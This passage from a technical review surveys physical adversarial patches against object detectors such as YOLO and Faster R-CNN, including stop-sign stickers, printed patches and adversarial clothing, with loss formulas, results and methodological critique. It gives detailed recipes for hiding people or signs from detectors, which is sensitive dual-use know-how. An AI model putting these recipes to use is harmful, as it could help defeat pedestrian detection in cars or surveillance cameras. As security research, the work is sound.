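| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because each comes from 209 to 249 frames of a short video in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Eykholt and colleagues gave no matching figures for an unaltered sign, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors. The transfer attacks on Faster R-CNN also faced an easier test, because its confidence threshold was 0.8 and YOLOv2's was only 0.1.

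Even so, YOLOv2 missed the sign in most frames, which weakens the argument that a majority vote across frames would protect the car. A vote over a short run of frames might still work at close range, because YOLOv2 often recognised the sign once the stickers began to leave the picture. Eykholt and colleagues tested only the detector and left open how its errors would affect a car's control system.

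In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN. They averaged the classification loss over all proposed regions as well as random views. NMS has no useful gradient, so they treated the regions that survived it as fixed within each step. They altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

This study had the control that the YOLOv2 experiment lacked. In three slow drives through a car park, an ordinary stop sign stood next to an altered one. Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in all 1,217 frames but recognised the altered signs in only one.

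Indoors, however, all three of the strongest patterns failed in the one photograph taken from 60 degrees, which Chen and colleagues attributed to not having simulated that distortion. The attack also transferred poorly, as six of seven other detectors recognised one of these signs in all 15 indoor photographs. EOT therefore only partly answered the sceptics. Its patterns survived changes of distance and angle, but only over views like those simulated, and the changes to the signs were obvious.

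### DPatch: a patch away from the object

Stickers have to go on the sign itself, but a detector processes the whole image, so a patch elsewhere in the scene might also affect it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *DPatch* by placing a 40-by-40-pixel patch in the top left corner of each picture. They replaced the correct labels with a single box around the patch and minimised the detector's ordinary training loss, to make the detector find the patch and ignore everything else.

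Liu and colleagues report that YOLO's mAP on PASCAL VOC fell from 65.7% to 0, although their figures for the 20 classes average 3.4%. A patch optimised on YOLO also cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1% to 1.7%.

The DPatch tests all used image files, and the patches were not valid images. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) pointed out that DPatch did not limit its pixel values to the range between black and white, so no screen or printer could reproduce such a patch. When they repeated the attack on YOLOv3 without the limit, AP50 fell from 55.4% to 9.2%. With valid colours it fell only to 39.6%, slightly lower than with a random patch. The second test also varied the patch's position, angle and brightness, so the colour limit may not explain the whole difference.

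Lee and Kolter had more success with the idea than the original experiment by raising the training loss for the real objects instead. Under the same stricter conditions, their patch reduced AP50 to 13.8%. A printed copy made YOLOv3 miss objects in front of a webcam without covering them, though it had less effect on objects further away.

### From stop signs to people

By the end of 2018, researchers had established that a printed pattern could make a standard detector miss a stop sign over a useful range of views. It was less clear whether anyone would bother to use one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

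Stop signs were also a convenient target. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because they are flat and easy to print. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) also describes attacks that hid cars and monitors, but its main measurements use a stop sign to allow comparison with the earlier work. Stop signs within one country have the same shape, colours and usually lettering, so a pattern made for one fits the others, and a poster can cover the whole sign.

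People differ in build, clothing and posture, and they bend and turn. To hide them from a detector, a printed pattern has to lower the "person" score for people it was not optimised on, while covering only a small part of each body. The stop-sign experiments could not show whether this was possible. The first printed patches against people appeared in 2019.

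## 2019 and 2020: the detector's own scores become the loss for a printed patch

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) described a printed square, about 40 centimetres wide, that could make YOLOv2 miss the person holding it. The main part of the loss was the detector's own objectness score. Researchers still build on this method. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses the same detector, photographs and score.

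### One patch for many people

Thys and colleagues froze the weights of a YOLOv2 model trained on COCO and optimised only the pixels of the patch. The stop-sign attacks had simulated many views of one object, but Thys and colleagues used real photographs of many different pedestrians from the INRIA dataset. They preferred INRIA to COCO because its pictures mostly show whole bodies. COCO's person labels include even lone hands, which leaves no consistent place to put a patch.

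The patch starts as random colours, and each round of optimisation has four steps:

1. The detector marks the people in a batch of unaltered photographs.
2. The program pastes the current patch onto the middle of each person. It first rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees, changes its size, brightness and contrast at random, and adds noise.
3. The detector processes the altered photographs, and the program computes the loss from the scores.
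4. Backpropagation gives the gradient for every pixel of the patch, and a standard optimiser called Adam adjusts the pixels.

The random changes in the second step are a form of expectation over transformation. The detector supplies the boxes, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand.

The loss has three terms:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{nps}}+\beta L_{\text{tv}}+L_{\text{obj}}$$

The first two terms penalise unprintable colours and rough patterns, as in the stop-sign attack on YOLOv2. The researchers set their weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, by trial. The non-printability term compares each pixel $p$ of the patch $P$ with a list $C$ of colours that a printer can produce, and adds the distance to the nearest one:

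$$L_{\text{nps}}=\sum_{p\in P}\;\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

Suppose a printer could produce only three shades of grey, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pixel of 0.55 would add 0.05 to the loss, and a white pixel of 1.0 would add 0.1.

For the total-variation term, write $h$ and $v$ for the differences between a pixel and its next neighbour in the horizontal and vertical directions. The term is

$$L_{\text{tv}}=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{h^2+v^2}$$

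A pixel of 0.5 with neighbours of 0.8 and 0.9 adds 0.5, while a pixel in an area of uniform colour adds nothing.

Only the last term involves the detector. It is the highest objectness score among all the candidate boxes in the picture:

$$L_{\text{obj}}=\max_i o_i(x)$$

Thys and colleagues adapted the disappearance attack of Eykholt and colleagues, which minimised the highest stop-sign probability. They replaced that class probability with a score for the presence of any object, and tested whether the change helped.

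### Which score to lower

They optimised one patch to lower objectness, another to lower the "person" score and a third to lower the product of the two. They then pasted each patch into the INRIA test photographs, with the same random changes as before, and counted how many people YOLOv2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4.

| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| No patch | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
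| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

Recall without a patch is 100% because the detector's own output on the unaltered photographs counts as the correct answer. The noise patch hid about 13% of people from the detector just by covering part of the body. The objectness patch hid 74%, so most of its effect came from its pattern. The class-score patch hid only about 10 percentage points more people than the noise patch.

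Most failures occurred when the patch was not centred on the person, which is unsurprising because the optimisation had always placed it in the centre. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They reported that it worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right position, but gave no success rate.

Lowering the class score may also lead the detector to report the box under another label. One of the patches optimised on the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. YOLOv2's class scores must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others and makes such relabelling more likely. Thys and colleagues also noted that a patch that works by resembling a teddy bear should transfer less well to a detector that was not trained on that class.

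Relabelling a person as "teddy bear" would still defeat an alarm that responds only to people, but a car that brakes for any obstacle might stop anyway. The best score to attack therefore depends partly on what the system does with the label.

### Hiding a car and relabelling it

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, tested the same three losses on a parked car. They displayed patches on flat screens attached to its back and side. In some tests, they changed the patch as the camera moved around the car. They kept the total-variation term but dropped the printability term, because a screen can show colours that a printer cannot.

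To see what each loss did, the researchers mapped YOLOv2's output over its grid. For each cell, they added up the objectness scores of its boxes and recorded the highest-scoring class. The objectness patches lowered the total in every cell, and the detector reported nothing. The class-score patches left objectness mostly unchanged but changed the highest-scoring class in most cells, so YOLOv2 still drew a box around the car but labelled it "person".

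The product patches reduced objectness only slightly, although the researchers had expected a large fall. Most of the reduction in the product therefore had to come from the class score. These patches still worked best in most of the physical tests. The table gives the share of video frames in which YOLOv2 reported no car.

| Test | Objectness loss | Class loss | Product loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the car, one patch per screen | 0% | 9.5% | 90% |
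| Back of the car, one patch per screen | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74% |
| Back of the car, two patches in turn | 40% | 81% | 67.6% |
| Quarter circle round the car | 40% | 41.3% | 80% |
| Quarter circle, outdoors in sunshine | 15% | 21.6% | 23.2% |

Objectness came last in every row, whereas it had come first for Thys and colleagues. One reason is that a frame counted as a success if the label "car" was absent, even if the detector reported a bus or a truck in the same place. Hoory and colleagues therefore repeated the quarter-circle test with patches optimised against all three labels, and counted only frames without any of them. The class loss then scored 35%, below objectness at 44%, but the product still led with 72%. This stricter count still included frames where the detector labelled the car as something else, such as "cake" or "boat".

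The ranking is less certain than these gaps suggest. On the side of the car, the success rate was 90% with one product patch but 12% when switching between two. The set-ups were similar, so the results may depend heavily on the particular patch. The main tests also used only one car, in one underground car park.

Other evidence supports the product, at least in some settings. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) reports that the product consistently did better than objectness alone in a black-box attack on a small version of YOLOv3. Objectness nevertheless remained the most common choice. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight methods that came after the one by Thys and colleagues. Four minimise objectness, two minimise the product and two minimise the class score. Researchers use the class score alone for detectors that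 have no objectness score.

### Reducing many boxes to one number

A detector produces thousands of scores, but an optimiser needs a single number to minimise. Using the maximum score matches the attacker's aim most directly, since a person stays hidden only if every box scores below the threshold. It also takes little computation. *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) minimises the product for only the highest-scoring box in each picture to speed up the optimisation. The drawback is that each step acts on only one box per picture.

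The mean uses every box, but the patch with the lower mean may not be the one that hides the person. Suppose ten boxes could represent a person and the detection threshold is 0.5. Patch A leaves one box at 0.55 and nine at 0.05, for a mean of 0.10, but the detector still reports the person because one box is above the threshold. Patch B hides the person by leaving all ten boxes at 0.30, even though its mean is higher.

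Some researchers still use the mean. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes the average confidence of the detected objects in its loss. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), Yan, Hu and colleagues average only the "person" boxes above a set confidence, so that boxes the detector would discard anyway do not lower the average. They also add terms for the boxes' position and overlap. Changing the position alone is not enough. When Cao and colleagues optimised a patch only to move the box away from the person, the overlap fell to about 0.6 but the detector still reported the person.

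Wu and colleagues chose a third option, a squared hinge over all candidates. Write $t_i$ for the raw score of box $i$, before the sigmoid. For two-stage detectors this score measures objectness, and for YOLO they describe it as the strength of the "person" class. Their loss for one picture is

$$L=\sum_i \max(t_i+1,\,0)^2$$

A box with a raw score below −1 adds nothing to the loss. The detector considers a box occupied when its raw score is above 0, so the cutoff at −1 leaves a small safety margin. Wu and colleagues wanted to avoid wasting the patch's limited capacity on boxes already well below the threshold. In the example above, the hinge loss is about 1.44 for patch A and 0.23 for patch B, so it correctly ranks B as the better patch.

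### Why confident detections give weak gradients

Thys and colleagues defined their loss on the objectness score itself, which lies between 0 and 1. This causes a difficulty when the detector is very confident. The sigmoid function is almost flat near 0 and 1, so a change in the raw score $t$ hardly affects the final score there. Its slope is

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\sigma(t)\,\big(1-\sigma(t)\big)$$

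In a photograph of two people, the best box for the first person might have a raw score of 2, which gives an objectness of 0.88 and a slope of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. The best box for the second might have a raw score of 6, which gives an objectness of 0.998 and a slope of 0.0025. If a change to the patch lowered both raw scores by 0.1, the first objectness would fall by about 0.01 and the second by about 0.00025.

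The gradient for each pixel is this slope multiplied by the pixel's effect on the raw score. If the pixels affect both raw scores equally, the second person's gradient is about 43 times smaller, even though the detector is more certain of that person and the attack must lower that person's score further. This is called saturation.

For a single box, saturation may do little harm. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so its size doesn't matter unless it becomes too small for the computer to represent, and Adam rescales small gradients. But a patch loss adds several terms together, and a term with a small gradient can have little effect on the update. In a batch of photographs, the patch would change mainly in response to the people the detector was already less sure of. Saturation also doesn't shrink the gradients of the smoothness and printability terms, so they could outweigh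 the detection term for the most confident boxes.

The table compares the slopes of three possible losses for a single box. A raw score of −3 corresponds to an objectness of 0.05, which is low enough for most detectors to discard the box.

| Loss for one box | Slope at −3 | Slope at 2 | Slope at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectness, $\sigma(t)$ | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.0025 |
| Raw score, $t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
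| Squared hinge, $\max(t+1,0)^2$ | 0 | 6 | 14 |

A loss on objectness has a steeper slope for a box that is already hidden than for one with a raw score of 6. A loss on the raw score has the same slope for every box, and a squared hinge loss is steepest for the most confident boxes.

*Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) follows the procedure of Thys and colleagues, except that it takes the highest score before the sigmoid. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) also uses raw scores, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* did for image classifiers in 2016. Taking the maximum before the sigmoid instead of after it changes only the size of the gradient. The selected box is the same, because a higher raw score always gives a higher objectness.

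The raw score's slope stays at 1 however low the score falls, so an optimiser can keep reducing the loss by lowering an already hidden person's score from −3 to −10, which gains the attacker nothing. The hinge avoids this by becoming flat once the score falls to −1.

Saturation may also explain the surprising result of the car experiment, in which Hoory and colleagues found that the optimiser mostly lowered the class score. They did not test this explanation. When a loss multiplies two scores, the one closer to 1 has the weaker gradient. With an objectness of 0.95 and a class score of 0.92, lowering the raw class score reduces the product about 1.6 times as fast as lowering the raw objectness by the same amount.

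### From YOLO to Faster R-CNN and back

Thys and colleagues' patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Hoory and colleagues' patches fooled YOLOv3 in only 10.5% to 13.8% of frames and did not work on two relatives of Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues examined transfer more systematically by optimising patches on 10,000 COCO photographs of people, using a different detector each time, and testing every patch on all the detectors. The table gives AP for people in digital tests. Its Faster R-CNN is a version that combines features at several scales.

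| Patch | AP of Faster R-CNN | AP of YOLOv2 | AP of YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Optimised on Faster R-CNN | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Optimised on YOLOv3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

Covering people with plain grey lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by 32 points, so the grey row is the fairer baseline. Every optimised patch still had a clear effect on every detector compared with that baseline. The YOLOv2 patch was the best overall. It worked almost as well on YOLOv3 as a patch made for YOLOv3, and slightly better on Faster R-CNN than that detector's own patch. The Faster R-CNN patch transferred less well to YOLOv3, leaving it with an AP of 40.2.

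The choice of photographs is probably part of the reason these patches transferred when the earlier ones had not. Wu and colleagues also made a YOLOv2 patch from INRIA instead of COCO. The printed patch worked very well on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors. INRIA has a few hundred training images of pedestrians, and Hoory and colleagues used 471 video frames of a single car. A more varied set of pictures, such as COCO, may force a patch to exploit weaknesses that detectors share. The studies also differed in their losses and measures of success, so the photographs may not explain the whole difference.

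The patches affected other classes too. On PASCAL VOC, a patch optimised on people cut AP for televisions from 75.4 to 12.4, while a grey patch cut it only to 61.8. Wu and colleagues suggested that the "person" patch might affect so many classes because people appear in pictures alongside most of them.

### What survived printing

Wu and colleagues then printed posters of ten patterns and photographed people holding them at 15 locations, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. They counted an attack as a full success only if the detector drew no box for the person. A box covering less than half of the person counted as a partial success.

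The optimised posters worked better than the controls but less well than in the digital tests. The YOLOv2 poster lowered AP the most, and Faster R-CNN with multi-scale features was the most resistant detector. One control, the YOLOv2 poster held upside down, did poorly despite having the same colours and shapes, which is good evidence that the attack depends on the specific pattern and not just on a busy texture.

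To find out why the posters were less effective, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls. They printed 20 COCO photographs, laid small printed patches over the people and photographed the result. This removed most of the difficulties of a real scene, such as a person holding a poster at the wrong angle, but kept the effects of the camera. The patches on the dolls worked only slightly better than the posters. Wu and colleagues concluded that the loss came mainly from the camera's processing, limited resolution and image compression.

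They also printed the patterns on clothing and took 360 photographs at ten locations. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern had a success rate of about 50% against YOLOv2 but worked poorly against other detectors. A pattern optimised with simulated fabric creases did worse than the ordinary one, probably because the simulation made the optimisation harder.

The clothes lowered AP more clearly than they hid people. When the detector found the wearer, it often drew several boxes around parts of the body, and AP counts poorly fitting boxes as false alarms. Cao and colleagues later extended this criticism to the field in general. They show pictures in which mAP has dropped almost to zero although the detector still boxes at least part of every person. A car would probably still brake for a box around someone's upper body. They propose counting a person as hidden only if no reported box overlaps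 them at all, and many published attacks look weaker under this rule.

### Hiding, inventing and relabelling objects

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that the same scores could produce other kinds of error. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, attacked YOLOv3 with its own training loss. TOG stands for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". Unlike a patch, the attack makes faint changes to almost every pixel of an image file. The attacker writes down a false list of objects, $O^*$, and moves the image towards it in small steps of size $\alpha$:

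$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},O^*)\big)\Big)$$

This is PGD with a detector's loss in place of a classifier's. The projection $\Pi$ kept every colour value within about 8 levels of the original on the 0 to 255 scale.

To hide everything, the attacker leaves the list empty. No box then has an object to match, so the position and class terms of the training loss disappear. What remains, apart from a constant weight, is the penalty for objectness where there is no object:

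$$L(x,\varnothing)\;\propto\;-\sum_i\log\big(1-o_i(x)\big)$$

This penalty is a cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a score between 0 and 1. Its slope with respect to the raw score equals the objectness, so it does not saturate for confident boxes. The slope is 0.88 at a raw score of 2 and 0.998 at 6. Attacks that use the training loss therefore avoid the weak gradients of the previous example without leaving out the sigmoid.

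Reversing the sign of the step raises objectness everywhere, so the detector reports objects that do not exist. To relabel objects, the attacker keeps the original boxes in the list, changes their labels and lowers the whole training loss. In a demonstration on two pictures, the attack made the detector label a stop sign as an umbrella, but the detector still found the person in one picture and the car in the other. The table gives the results for YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC after ten steps.

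| Attack | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 83.43% |
| Hide all objects | 0.31% |
| Invent objects | 1.41% |
| Relabel as the second most likely class | 4.58% |
| Relabel as the least likely class | 1.73% |
| Hide all objects, with one pattern for every image | 14.16% |

All the attacks made the detector nearly useless, but mAP does not distinguish between a picture with no boxes and one full of false boxes. A follow-up by Chow, Liu and colleagues, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), defined a separate success rate for each kind of error. Hiding succeeds for an object if no box covers it any longer. Inventing succeeds for an image if the detector reports more objects than before. Relabelling requires the original box to remain, with the label the attacker chose.

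The method in the last row of the table is the most similar to a patch, because a single pattern has to work on any image. Making the pattern took 8 hours for a smaller YOLOv3, but adding it to an image took about a thousandth of a second. It was less effective than a pattern made for each image.

*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) offers a possible reason why objectness is such a useful target. In an analysis of YOLOv4, images altered through the objectness loss partly resembled both those altered through the class loss and those altered through the position loss, although these two groups did not overlap with each other. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a two-dimensional map of complex data, which can distort distances.

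The faint changes were much more fragile than patches. Chow and colleagues optimised a general attack, which raised the whole training loss, for an input size of 416 pixels. At that size it cut YOLOv3's mAP to 0.56%, but when they resized the altered images to 352 pixels, mAP recovered to 25.26%. Changes made for YOLOv3 also had less effect on other detectors. They lowered the mAP of a second YOLOv3, with a different feature extractor, only from 71.84% to 60.13%, and Faster R-CNN's only from 67.37% to 55.57%. Wu and colleagues had a larger effect across detectors with a patch that covered only part of each person, but they could change its pixels by any amount and had optimised it over thousands of photographs.

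## 2020 to 2026: patches for clothing, natural-looking patches and patches for unseen detectors

The 2019 patch was garish, worked best on flat cardboard held towards the camera, and was effective mainly against the detector it was optimised on. Later researchers kept the detector's score as the core of the loss, but some simulated moving cloth, some optimised a whole fabric or the input of an image generator, and others took the score from several detectors at once.

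### Cloth that folds

A shirt stretches and wrinkles as its wearer walks, which distorts a printed pattern in ways that rotation and resizing cannot imitate. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured these distortions by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filming people moving in it, and locating the corners of the squares in the video frames. The shift of each corner between two frames shows how the cloth moved at that point.

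A thin plate spline, a standard formula for smooth bending, fills in the movement between the corners. For a point $q$ with coordinates $(x,y)$, the horizontal shift is

$$\Delta(q)=a_0+a_1x+a_2y+\sum_i c_i\,U\big(\lVert q-q_i\rVert\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

and a second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. The first three terms move, stretch or slant the whole pattern. The sum adds local bending around the corners $q_i$. The researchers chose the coefficients to match the measured shifts, then bent the pattern in the same way during optimisation. The loss was the highest "person" probability in the frame, averaged over many cloth shapes and lighting conditions.

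The table gives the share of video frames in which the attack succeeded, meaning that the detector missed the wearer but still found a companion in ordinary clothes. For the first row, the researchers ran the 2019 code on their own videos.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
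| New method without cloth bending | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method with cloth bending | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Xu and colleagues raised the printed shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 by 20 percentage points by simulating how the cloth deforms. Wu and colleagues had found that simulated creases made their pattern less effective. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues took their distortions from videos of a real shirt, though the two studies also used different pictures and tests. Xu and colleagues used a detection threshold of 0.7, which made the attack easier than the 0.4 that Thys and colleagues had used.

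The shirt worked within about 20 degrees of straight ahead and up to 4 metres away. Success fell sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view.

### Patterns for people who turn

Repeating a patch all over a garment does not solve this problem, because the camera may capture only pieces of several copies. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the intact 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's AP from 100% to 35.2%, but random cut-outs from a tiled version lowered it only to 82.7%.

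They therefore optimised a texture so that any piece of it should work. First, they trained a small network to turn a grid of random numbers into a texture, using the average confidence of the detector's boxes as the main loss. All the network's layers are convolutional, so a larger grid gives a larger texture with the same properties throughout. They then froze the network and searched for the best small block of input numbers. During this search they treated the block's opposite edges as joined, so that they could repeat the block without creating weak seams. Random cut-outs from the finished texture lowered AP to 36.2%, almost as far as the intact patch did.

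A tailor made the printed fabric into clothes, and three people wearing them turned in a circle 2 metres from a camera. Against YOLOv2, the success rate, averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for clothing in random colours. The garments worked almost perfectly from the front and back but less well from the side, where the camera sees less fabric, and they became less effective with distance.

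Textures optimised separately for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN reached 70% and 93%, though the researchers halved the size of YOLOv3's input images. They described the textures' transfer between detectors as "not very good".

### Optimising the input of an image generator

These patterns fool detectors but attract human attention. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. They left the generator's weights alone and searched for the input that gives the best patch:

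$$\min_z\; L\big(G(z)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the detector's score for a person wearing the patch. Backpropagation carries the gradient of $L$ through the patch's pixels and the generator to $z$. Hu, Kung and colleagues also kept $z$ close to its starting point, because image quality drops when $z$ moves too far.

Restricting a patch to a generator's output usually weakens the attack, because that output excludes most patterns that strongly affect a detector. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared patches of equal area on YOLOv2. The detector's AP was 67.75% with a grey patch, 38.03% with the GAN patch and 5.66% with the 2019 patch. Relative to the grey patch, the GAN patch lowered AP about half as much as the 2019 patch did.

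Newer methods use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing random noise in steps, usually guided by a text description. *DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a chosen picture, such as a cat, and limits how far the optimiser may alter the model's internal representation of it. A second round of optimisation raised the success rate against YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, from 65.6% to 69.9%, but lowered the patch's similarity to a text description of the original picture from 73.2% to 60.0%.

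*Diff-NAT*, presented by Yan, Zou and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, also allows a diffusion patch to change its subject. It starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog", then alternates between adjusting the numbers that represent the word "dog" and adjusting the starting noise. Changing the word's numbers can shift the picture towards another animal or object. The loss is the highest product of objectness and "person" score. On YOLOv3, adjusting both reduced AP to 22.87%, compared with 32.97% for the word alone and 56.53% for the noise alone.

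Their best-known result is on YOLOv2, where AP fell to 4.37%, compared with 9.70% for the best earlier natural-looking method in their comparison. This suggests that making a patch look natural need not weaken it much against YOLOv2, but the comparison is inexact. Three studies that used the INRIA photographs give YOLOv2's AP under the 2021 GAN patch as 12.06%, 38.03% and 54.71%. Differences in patch size, the particular patch and the way of calculating AP can each change the result by more than 5 points.

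The evidence that these patches look natural is a vote in which 45 people each picked the four most natural patches from a mixed set. The winner, with 34 votes, was made for YOLOv3 and had lowered that detector's AP to 22.87%. A different patch had lowered YOLOv2's AP to 4.37%. The vote compared patches only with one another, so it is unclear whether a passer-by would notice one on a shirt.

### Why a patch overfits its detector

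An attacker often doesn't know which detector a camera uses. Xu and colleagues' shirt succeeded in only 10% to 13% of frames in digital tests on a detector other than the one used to make it. Huang and colleagues explain this by comparing patch optimisation to training a network. A network trained on too few pictures overfits, meaning that it learns their peculiarities and does badly on new ones. In patch optimisation, the patch is trained and the detector is part of the training data, so a patch made with only one detector can overfit to that detector, however many photographs are used.

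Learning theory gives a rough guide to the remedy. The gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log c}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $c$ measures how complex the model can be. An attacker can therefore use more detectors or make the patch simpler. The formula is only an analogy here, because it assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases to come, and a few downloaded detectors are not.

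*DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how severe the problem can be. The table gives AP on the INRIA photographs. None of the patches were optimised using YOLOv4.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.68% | 87.00% | 94.60% |
| Random noise | 76.85% | 85.95% | 91.67% |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 | 15.02% | 59.73% | 49.49% |
| Optimised on YOLOv3 | 65.99% | 32.89% | 84.97% |
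| Optimised on both | 13.19% | 29.20% | 44.05% |

The YOLOv3 patch was only slightly better than random noise against YOLOv4. The patch made with both YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 did much better, but the patch made with YOLOv2 alone had most of that advantage. The choice of detector may matter as much as the number of detectors used.

### Combining several detectors

The simplest way to use several detectors is to average their losses. The drawback, as with averaging over boxes, is that a patch can reach a low average by fooling one detector thoroughly and another hardly at all.

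Xu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues therefore adjust the weight $w_k$ of each detector during optimisation:

$$\min_p\;\max_w\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(p)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

The weights add up to 1. The inner step gives more weight to the detector that the patch $p$ fools least, and the outer step improves the patch under those weights. The last term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. A large $\gamma$ makes them nearly equal, so the objective is close to the plain average.

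In the digital T-shirt tests, this raised success against Faster R-CNN from 32% to 47% but lowered it against YOLOv2 from 60% to 53%. Patches made for a single detector did better, reaching 61% on Faster R-CNN and 74% on YOLOv2. Tan and colleagues found that the plain average worked nearly as well for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, which are similar. They also tried five sets of fixed weights for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, but none produced a patch that worked on both.

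Optimising a patch against an additional detector can reduce transfer. When Tan and colleagues added Faster R-CNN to the pair of YOLO versions, YOLOv4's AP under attack rose from 44.05% to 70.85%. A patch has limited room, so patterns that work against Faster R-CNN may displace those that work against YOLO.

### Making one detector act like many

T-SEA, short for "transfer-based self-ensemble attack", needs only one detector. Huang and colleagues first corrected two training settings of the 2019 method. They stopped the step size from shrinking too early, and made the patch smaller during optimisation, which favours large shapes that survive resizing. They then added three kinds of random variation:

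- They cropped, rotated and recoloured the photographs slightly.
- They altered the detector by multiplying the output of some of its internal blocks by a random number between 0 and 2.
- They covered a random square of the patch with grey, so that the attack could not depend on one small area.

Patches made with YOLOv2 were tested on seven other detectors. The detectors' average AP was 36.46% with the 2019 patch, 16.59% with corrected training settings and 9.16% with the full method. Nearly three-quarters of the reduction therefore came from better training settings, which suggests that earlier studies had underestimated how well a simple patch could transfer.

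A patch's effect on other detectors depends on the detector used to make it. A T-SEA patch made with YOLOv3 left the other detectors with an average AP of 40.28%. Patches also overfit the photographs used to make them. A patch made with YOLOv5 on INRIA cut that detector's AP to 1.37% on other INRIA pictures, but only to 37.28% on pictures of people from COCO.

### TriPatch and the problem of old test models

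In April 2026, Yan, Hu and colleagues published TriPatch, a method that adds terms for the position and overlap of boxes to the confidence loss. They made a patch with each of eight detectors, including YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and tested every patch on all eight. On INRIA, AP was between 0.89% and 28.40% when a detector was tested on the patch made with it, and at most 44.25% for any combination of patch and detector.

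The details are harder to interpret because the table's labels and the text differ on which axis shows the attacked detector. If the labels are right, patches made with YOLOv2 worked better against every other detector than that detector's own patch, which is implausible. If the text is right, patches made for other detectors left YOLOv8 with an AP of 12% to 21% and YOLOv9 with 15% to 26%. That would be strong transfer, but the study had no plain grey patch as a control to show how much of the effect came from covering the body.

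The claim that TriPatch beats earlier methods is also doubtful. Yan, Hu and colleagues report 6.19% for TriPatch on YOLOv5 and 8.76% for T-SEA, but Huang and colleagues had reported 1.37% for T-SEA in the paper that introduced it. By that paper's figures, T-SEA is stronger than TriPatch on five of the six detectors that both studies attacked. The studies used different input sizes, so neither set of figures establishes which method is stronger.

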